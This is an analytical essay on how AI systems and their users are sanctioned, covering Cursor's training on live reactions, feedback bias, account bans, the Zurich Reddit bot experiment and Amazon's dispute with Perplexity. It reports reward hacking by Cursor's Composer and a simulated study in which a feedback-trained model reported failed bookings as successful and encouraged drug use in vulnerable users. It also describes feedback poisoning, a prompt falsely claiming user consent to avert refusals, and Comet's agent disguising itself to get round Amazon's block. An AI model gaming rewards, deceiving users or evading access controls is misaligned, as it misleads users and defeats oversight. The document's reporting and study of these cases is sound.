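Cursor has trained two systems on live reactions. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Almost every Tab suggestion produces a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an independent attempt to build a system similar to Tab. It counts pressing the Tab key as acceptance, and making a different edit or going ten seconds without pressing the key as rejection. RLinf had enough of these reactions that it could use them directly as the reward, without training a model to predict them.

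C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version released that September made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. That helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, but acceptance rates can mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code programmers keep.

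*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the result on standard tests and releases it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

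Composer's training also produced two cases of reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. Training then favoured broken calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. It began asking too many clarifying questions to put off risky edits, whereas Meta's training had made its chatbot ask too few. Cursor's staff noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

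Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in a simulation, since people with work to finish will reject bad results. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report," they write. This is partly right, because code often fails visibly. But Cursor found the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and it does not say when either fault occurred or was fixed. Although Cursor can retrain Composer in five hours, it may take much longer to discover what has gone wrong.

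### Who doesn't press the button

Most users never rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The users who do respond may not be representative of all users. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than neutral ones. Heavy users may also be overrepresented. In a survey of chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81% of those who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who stopped early had rated it, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

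People outside the conversation have no feedback button, and the model's answer may barely mention them. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one did.

Users can also approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also approved more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. They approved much less often than average when they had acted on its advice in a way that did not reflect their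 own values, and they often showed signs of regret.

A thumbs-down can therefore catch a harm that the user recognises in time. The study can't show that users preferred the harmful parts, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on the problem, so a broader reward may neither increase nor reduce harmful answers.

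### Noise and manipulation

Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" has told the developer what was missing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such comments in two large collections of conversations. They found that using the content of complaints in training helped a model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was a worse guide because some users praised a model for going along with improper requests.

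In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked two models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. Researchers often use another language model to judge which of two answers is better, but the judge in this study missed much of the gain. When only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

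Earlier studies may therefore have underrated feedback. But the figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated test of whether a revision had fixed the problem. The models were also correcting one answer at a time, which is easier than learning a lasting lesson. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only about 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan is stating a personal preference rather than pointing out a mistake that other users would want corrected.

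Some feedback is also dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a single user's votes can change what a feedback-trained model tells everyone else.

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users and found that it learned to manipulate them. As a booking assistant, it learned to report failed bookings as successful, because the users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage harm in those users and behave normally with the rest. Adding safety training or filtering the data with another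 model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The faults that developers have since reported in live products, such as Meta's needless farewells and ChatGPT's flattery, are much milder than a simulated therapist recommending drugs. But a live test that reports averages could easily miss behaviour confined to one user in fifty. In the ratings of Claude, real users sometimes approved of the chatbot confirming their false beliefs, which suggests that the incentive in the simulation also exists outside it. No one has yet proven that training on real reactions has taught a deployed model to pick out vulnerable people.

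### Is a reaction a sanction?

A heart is not a sanction because it doesn't express disapproval or impose a burden. A missing heart doesn't express disapproval either, since 99.9% of messages don't get one, though Meta's training data labels all of those messages 0. Meta could have chosen the thumbs-down, which was linked to lower odds that a new user would still be active in the second week. It chose the heart partly because, of the reactions it compared, the heart had the strongest positive link with users staying.

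A programmer who ignores a suggestion from Tab is only declining it. Users who send Composer dissatisfied messages come closer to sanctioning it, and some of them are probably objecting to a real breach, such as a change to a file they had said to leave alone. But a training process that counts all dissatisfaction alike gives these objections the same weight as annoyance at a justified refusal.

Training on live reactions mostly transmits customer demand, with some sanctions mixed in. That is a missed opportunity, because this kind of training avoids several of the usual obstacles to an indirect sanction. Each reaction is tied to the answer that caused it, no manager has to rule on each complaint, and the model's weights can change within hours. The change then reaches every user of the new version, including those who liked the old behaviour. A developer could give reports of specific breaches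 their own weight in training, as Meta does with safety, but Meta's safety scores come from annotators applying the company's rules, so its users have no say in that part of the training.

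## AI companies ban accounts that break their terms of service

A developer that runs its own model can ban customers who misuse it. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A ban takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change the model, and the banned customer can often switch to a competitor.

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model, such as defrauding or harassing people. Closing an operator's account also stops any agent the operator runs on the developer's model, at least until the operator finds it another model. Banning a person who types into a chatbot is hardly an indirect sanction, because the ban falls on the person who broke the rule.

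### From a flagged message to a closed account

Developers automate much of the detection of violations with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as harassment or self-harm. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, each set up to spot a particular kind of violation, and several can monitor one conversation at once. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

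Human investigators look for misuse that a classifier may miss. In a report on its work in 2024, OpenAI described investigators who searched for fraud and other abuse and acted against the accounts involved. Users and outsiders could also report content. A separate automated system recorded each account's violations and warned users that further violations could end their accounts. Human reviewers typically confirmed the individual violations that could lead to termination.

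Penalties are harsher for more serious or repeated offences. OpenAI can close an account immediately if the user uploads child sexual abuse material, while for a lesser breach it might only stop the user from sharing a conversation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Anthropic changed its list of penalties in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new texts. Anthropic can now warn a customer, slow down or cap the account's use, limit it in other ways, suspend it or terminate it. The policy used to apply "if we learn that you have violated" the rules and now applies "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. This lets Anthropic act sooner, but it will probably also penalize more innocent customers. The policy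 also separates blocking from punishment, so a classifier may block an answer without implying that the user did anything wrong.

A customer who thinks a ban is mistaken can appeal. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, which its Safeguards team reviews. Banned users can still export their data in the meantime. OpenAI's appeals also go to a human reviewer.

### What a ban leaves unchanged

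A ban removes a customer's access to a model but does not change the model's weights, system prompt or filters, so another customer who makes the same request will probably get the same answer. If the model should have refused, the ban penalises the person who asked without fixing the fault. A developer can respond to the incident by retraining the model or adding a classifier, and Anthropic reports using what it observes after release to improve safety. But that is a separate decision, and it may feel less urgent once the account is closed.

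Some breaches of the terms don't break a norm. Anthropic bans accounts opened in countries it doesn't support, and Google has cut people off for connecting disallowed coding tools to their subscriptions. Most people would agree that nobody should use a chatbot to run a scam, but far fewer have a view on either of these rules. Published totals combine such bans with those for fraud and abuse, so a large number of bans doesn't necessarily mean a lot of norm enforcement.

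### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, gives the most complete count. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) give figures for earlier periods. For late 2025, Anthropic gives the number of bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes the company's figures for appeals. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

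| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

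Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published the figures without explaining the increases. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The November policy came later, so it can't be the cause.

Software probably made most of the decisions to ban accounts, because Anthropic would have needed about 650 reviewers working eight hours every day to spend five minutes on each ban.

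### What the reversal rate can show

Because 96.5% of the banned accounts never appealed, the last column isn't an error rate and doesn't show that Anthropic gets 99.6% of its bans right. Some of those accounts belonged to spammers who opened another account instead. Others may have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong but didn't expect an appeal to help.

If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate as Anthropic reversed appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrongful. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The 42,000 reversals are probably too low an estimate, because some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers will reject some who do. But 42,000 isn't a strict minimum either, since reviewers may restore some accounts out of leniency and some reversals will concern bans from the previous period.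 The true number of wrongly banned accounts, which is not the same as the number of people, could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

Even a good classifier can flag many innocent customers. Suppose that a service has 100 million accounts and that people are misusing one in a hundred. Its classifier flags 95% of the misused accounts and only 0.1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 950,000 accounts and wrongly flag 99,000, so more than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to people who did nothing wrong. Human review before a ban would correct many of these mistakes, but it is expensive at this scale.

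Reversal rates elsewhere can be much higher. The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Many of these decisions concern a single post rather than a whole account, so they are only loosely comparable to account bans. A low reversal rate can come from accurate bans or from reviewers who rarely change their minds.

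OpenAI does not publish a comparable total. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, over eight times Anthropic's 15,079, but no overall number of bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes spreadsheets on its enforcement in the EU, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they classify warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content. No similar total for Google's AI products seems to be public.

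### OpenAI bans two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Russia and the other in Iran. Both were used in covert propaganda campaigns that hid behind seemingly independent organisations or journalists.

The Russian campaign ran a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

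Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they took credit for a fake email in May 2026 that told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine referring to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories did appear in the Peruvian and Polish press, but the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

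The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for well over a year when OpenAI announced the bans. The operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start, so OpenAI may have taken less time than that to ban them.

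OpenAI seems to have banned the right accounts, since there is no sign that the bans affected anyone outside the two campaigns. It is less clear that the bans worked. OpenAI judged that the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI and used it only "to make some of the workflows easier". Someone who loses access to ChatGPT can still write to a superior or pitch an article. OpenAI also rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of how far a campaign has spread, higher than any other it had disrupted, so much of the damage had already happened by the time of the bans.

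Publicity may hinder the campaigns more than the bans do, because editors who know about the false names can reject later pitches, whichever model helped write them. OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities but did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles. The American broadcaster NPR identified two of them.

### Google suspends a developer's account

On 28 November 2026 a software developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Millions of people saw it. According to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026), he had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents, and Google disabled the account while he was completing an identity check. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos if they broke Antigravity's rules.

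They had some reason to think so. In February, Google had cut off users who connected Antigravity to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an AI agent. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, blamed a surge of "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for everyone else. Mohan said these users had lost access only to Antigravity, but some told PiunikaWeb or posted online that Google had disabled their entire accounts. One published the email he received, which cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw.

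Google later lifted the bans linked to outside tools, and staff announced an automated "unban for all affected accounts" in the developer forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*. One user there had corrected the offending setting the evening before Google blocked him, and the block had halted his conservation work for a non-profit. Many of the people Google let back in had broken the terms, which is another reason not to assume every reversed ban was wrongful.

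Google's automated fraud checks led to Noah's suspension after he activated a free trial on an account he had left unused for some time. Google restored the account within a day, and Noah agreed that Antigravity had not caused the suspension. On 30 November Google called the suspension a false positive that had "nothing to do with AI usage". It added that its standard response to misuse of Antigravity or Gemini was to warn the user first and then disable only that service. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) describes the events day by day.

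Google then changed the terms anyway. The old terms put a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk (Gemini CLI is a related coding tool). By 1 December, Google promised in the new terms that a suspension would have "no impact on your broader Google account" and that users could appeal, according to Sharma (2026), *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. The new terms also allowed some uses of outside tools that the old ones had left unclear, but still banned sharing accounts.

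Developers' complaints led Google to target the penalty more narrowly in about three days. The new wording would not have helped Noah, because Google had not suspended him under the Antigravity terms. Google's wider use of text-message verification is relevant to his case because it should let more people unlock an account themselves, though a false alarm can still lock them out of everything until they do.

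Such a mistake does unusual harm at Google because one account covers so many services. One developer quoted by Copes pointed out that a customer banned from Claude or Grok loses a coding tool but keeps their email. Another developer complained that same weekend that a frozen Google Payments account had also stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. Neither he nor Noah had lost anything because of what an AI system did, yet several developers responded by avoiding Google's models, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who expected to do so for months.

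Sharma notes that most suspended users have only the appeal form. In Noah's case, a post seen by millions also put pressure on Google, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publicly promised a fix.

### Other providers and downloadable models

Even an accurate ban covers only one company's service, and campaigns often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that the people behind them may use different models at different stages. Each developer then sees only part of the activity, which makes the misuse harder to recognise, and its ban does not stop the rest. The unknown operator whose agent attacked a software maintainer had also spread the agent's work across several providers.

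OpenAI wrote about a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and had to ban accounts linked to it again a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the group's efforts to make videos with other companies' AI tools and post them on YouTube. The group also asked ChatGPT for video prompts, apparently to use in those tools, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

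A developer can't ban someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because there is no account to close. The developer also never sees the conversations. A licence may forbid the use, but the developer can't sue over a breach it doesn't know about, and it usually won't find out. If the person rents computing power instead, the company that owns the machines can enforce its own terms. Social networks can also ban accounts that post AI-written text, whichever model wrote it, as Reddit did with a university's undisclosed bots.

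Developers could make bans harder to escape by sharing lists of the people they have banned. This would be most useful against organised campaigns, which have the resources to move between services. But it would also spread each company's mistakes, and a customer wrongly flagged by one company's classifier might have to appeal to every company that uses the list.

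## Reddit bans undisclosed bots run by University of Zurich researchers

Reddit banned 21 accounts, probably in late 2024, that turned out to belong to an experiment by researchers linked to the University of Zurich. Another 13 accounts stayed open, and Reddit learned about the experiment only after the researchers disclosed it.

### The experiment

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own moderators and rules. In r/changemyview, which had about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a comment persuasive awards it a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

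*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, covers November 2024 to March 2025. Their software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each post to one of three methods of writing a reply. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

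The software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the accounts waited at least ten minutes before posting, perhaps to look less like bots.

| Source of comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
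| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments were probably more persuasive than the average human comment, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers left out more than half because the posts had since disappeared. The technology site The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of only 7.7%, though the comment total may include follow-up replies that the draft did not count separately. A delta also doesn't show that someone's opinion changed for long.

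The personal details made no clear difference, although collecting them was one of the most intrusive parts of the study. The researchers told the profiling model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false and was probably meant to stop the model from refusing.

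Some of the accounts also invented life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another, writing "as a Black man," opposed Black Lives Matter.

### How many accounts Reddit caught

Members of r/changemyview could not criticize the breach because they had not noticed it. According to the draft, they never voiced any suspicion that AI had written the comments.

Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts, or 62%, within the first two weeks, according to Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still access the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. The two-week figure comes from the researchers, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* mentions some confusion about the order of events. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers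 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Reddit seems to have taken them for ordinary fake accounts, since it did not know about the experiment.

The researchers said the remaining 13 accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined total, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. Each account therefore posted about once a day in a forum that received 7,000 posts daily, and would have been hard to spot by volume alone. The shadow bans made the experiment smaller, but the researchers still collected enough data for a draft paper.

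### The penalties for the researchers

In March 2025 the researchers sent the forum's moderators the draft and a list of accounts. They described this as a disclosure step in a university-approved study. The moderators described what happened next in a public post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

The moderators first complained to the university, asking it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without asking the ethics committee again. The university replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning and would review such studies more strictly. But it had no legal power to block publication, and it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important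 and the risks "minimal".

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on Saturday 26 April, after more than a month of correspondence. They locked the 13 accounts' comments but left them visible so members could see what the bots had written. Their announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

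On Monday 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. By Wednesday the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The university said the researchers had dropped the paper of their own accord. The timing suggests that pressure played a large part, because they dropped it after a few days of publicity and a legal threat, when a month of private complaint had not led them to do so.

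Of these measures, only the shadow bans clearly stopped any bots during the experiment. Reddit's final ban closed accounts that had already supplied the data for the draft. The warning, public criticism, legal threat and loss of the paper all penalised people, and depended on the researchers disclosing the experiment. Reddit had detected 21 suspicious accounts but had not traced them to anyone in Zurich. A propagandist or advertiser running the same software would have had no reason to tell the moderators about it.

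Penalizing researchers after they disclose an experiment may discourage others from disclosing theirs. The moderators argued that researchers need a reason not to experiment on communities this way, and that being unable to publish the results was a reasonable one. That seems right to me, particularly because academics usually want to publish and can hardly do so without revealing what they did.

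The penalties were also poorly targeted. The moderators kept the researchers' names secret at their request and removed comments that speculated about them, so most of the criticism fell on the university. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students worked on it. If the lead researcher also received the formal warning, it came from a former employer and probably had little effect. The university's stricter reviews will affect researchers who had nothing to do with the experiment. No outcome of its internal inquiry or of Reddit's legal demands seems to be public.

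None of this changed the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Their developers had not chosen to put them in the forum.

### Reddit's measures in 2026

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a policy on automated accounts. According to PPC Land (2026), Reddit was removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, a long-standing rate. Under the policy, permitted bots carry an "[App]" label, which began to appear on their profiles on 31 March. Reddit also promised to make it easier for users to report suspected bots.

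Reddit may require an account that shows signs of automation to prove that a person is behind it, and can restrict the account if it fails. Huffman said such checks would be rare and apply only to accounts that seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. People may still post AI-written text unless a forum forbids it.

These checks might not have stopped the Zurich researchers. One method is a passkey, a login that requires a physical action such as touching a fingerprint sensor. A passkey indicates that a person is present but not that each account belongs to a different person, so one researcher could have verified all 34 accounts. Reddit is also considering services such as World ID, which can confirm that someone is a distinct individual without revealing a name. Such a service would be a much bigger obstacle,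 though Reddit would still have to suspect an account before checking it.

By July, Reddit was using AI to look for bots from the moment someone created an account. According to company figures in 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), Reddit prevents 23 million views of spam, intercepts about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes each day. The figures don't measure how much Reddit misses.

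Some manipulation is still very cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the upvote range of posts that chatbots quote. Novaknown is a small site and the estimate is rough, but an advertiser could easily afford even ten times that price.

Reddit has good commercial reasons to keep bots out, since it sells advertising alongside its users' conversations and licenses those conversations to AI companies. Its rival Digg closed its app shortly before Huffman's announcement because it could not control a surge of bots, according to TechSpot. But stricter checks could drive users away. Several replied to Huffman that they would leave if he made identity checks compulsory.

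### Wrongful bans at Meta

Some Reddit users worried that the company would mistake them for bots and demand biometric data before letting them back in. Other users might report people with unpopular opinions as bots to silence them. Meta's users have described the harm a mistaken ban can do, although the best-known cases concern alleged fraud and child abuse material rather than suspected bots.

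*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Meta rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

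Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It said its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Neither claim shows how many people lose accounts by mistake. If human staff got 10,000 of every million decisions wrong, for example, the new tools would still get 8,700 wrong.

In another case, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the *Times* intervened. She lost access to 17 years of work and faced a damaging accusation, while the hackers lost only accounts they had stolen.

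### Why a banned bot loses so little

Excluding a person from a group takes away something that person values. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of r/changemyview, joined the forum after leaving most other social media and told Ho that he had found "a safe human place" there. If he were banned, he would lose his standing and the company of people he knew. The researchers' bots earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, but there is no sign that this mattered to the models, and the researchers cared about it only as evidence that the experiment was working.

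A ban on a bot therefore works mainly by raising its operator's costs. Suppose that each new account costs *c* and that a share *s* of accounts escapes detection. On average, the operator must spend *c*/*s* for each account that survives. In the Zurich experiment, 13 of 34 accounts survived, so each survivor took about 2.6 attempts. If Reddit had caught 95% of the accounts, each survivor would have taken 20. That might have discouraged a small research team, but an operator with software that opens accounts automatically would hardly notice. (The calculation assumes that Reddit does not learn to recognise the operator, which would make each further attempt harder.)

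Platforms can also raise *c*. After bot farms began exploiting a feature that let users hide their posting history, one Reddit moderator proposed limiting it to accounts at least a year old to "increase the $ cost of bot farming". Such rules also burden honest newcomers, and they are less effective because bot farms can buy old accounts.

Agents can also contest their bans with very little effort. Toot Wales is a Welsh server on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. On 7 September 2026 one of its administrators, jaz (2026), described being "rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account. After it was suspended, the agent appealed, listed the activities that the server's policy prohibited, and argued that it had done none of them. It also emailed the help line. jaz does not say whether the agent's operator had told it to appeal. Writing an appeal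 takes a person time, which discourages people who don't much care about an account. An agent can write one in seconds, but an administrator still has to read it.

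## Amazon and US banks shut out customers' AI agents

Amazon has been trying since August 2025 to keep one company's AI shopping agent out of its online store, so far without success. In October 2026, several large American banks restricted outside agents in general. These agents are harder to condemn than the undisclosed bots on Reddit because the customers they act for have usually given them permission.

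### What Amazon and Perplexity disagree about

The shopping agent is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. A user can tell Comet's assistant to find a cheap kettle on Amazon, and the assistant will search, compare the results and buy one through the user's account.

Amazon expects a customer's AI agent to identify itself and to leave if Amazon refuses it access. Its terms of service also limit agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), so an agent may browse products but not log in to buy them. Comet's assistant did log in, and it presented itself as an ordinary customer using Google's Chrome browser.

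Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter he wrote as Amazon's lawyer, argued that a shop needs to recognise agents to manage risks such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and did not let customers add an item to an existing delivery. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also has to filter out ad views by agents before it bills advertisers, who pay for people to see their ads.

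Perplexity replies that the assistant acts for the customer. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," the company wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. On this view, a customer who is free to shop on Amazon can choose to do it with Comet, and Amazon has no more reason to object to the assistant than to the customer's choice of browser.

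Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former employee of the browser maker Mozilla, mostly sides with the user. Browsers have long imitated one another when identifying themselves, because websites often disable features for unfamiliar ones. The post calls prompt injection a real danger with no complete defence, but doubts that it is worse for Amazon's customers than the serious security flaws found in every browser.

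This is a good answer to the complaint about prices and deliveries, since customers can decide for themselves whether Comet shops well. It is less convincing on identification. If Amazon could recognise an agent, it could watch for signs that someone had hijacked it, which would protect the customer too. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so Perplexity has a reason to hide its agent even if it wouldn't otherwise mind Amazon recognising it.

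Amazon's rule may be one shop's preference rather than a norm. Amazon points out in its complaint that other browsers identify their AI agents, which suggests some shared expectation that agents should be identified. A shared expectation that agents should leave when asked is more doubtful. People generally accept that a shop can turn a visitor away, but Amazon still wants the customer and objects only to the customer's tool. Most other large retailers welcomed shopping agents, according to 2025 research that PPC Land describes.

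### From the first warning to the lawsuit

The dates up to the lawsuit come from Amazon's letter and complaint, so they are one side's account. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began in November 2024 over "Buy with Pro", a feature that placed Amazon orders for Perplexity's subscribers through accounts Perplexity managed. Amazon objected on 19 November, and Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in Amazon's store unless the companies reached a deal.

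That warning worked for less than a year. Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025, at first for subscribers paying $200 a month. On 4 August Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that agents had to identify themselves and that Comet's agent was not allowed in the store. According to the complaint, he answered that Comet was not "agentic". On 19 August Amazon introduced a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

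Amazon complained twice more in September, this time to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. In a letter of 31 October, Kaba gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued on 4 November. Perplexity responded the same day with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

Several of the usual obstacles to an indirect sanction were missing here. Amazon spotted the agent within four weeks of Comet's launch, knew which company had made it, and could speak directly to the people in charge. Perplexity could also change Comet quickly, and did so within a day to get past the block. The sanction failed because Perplexity thought it was in the right and had a product to protect.

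### Who is using Amazon's computers?

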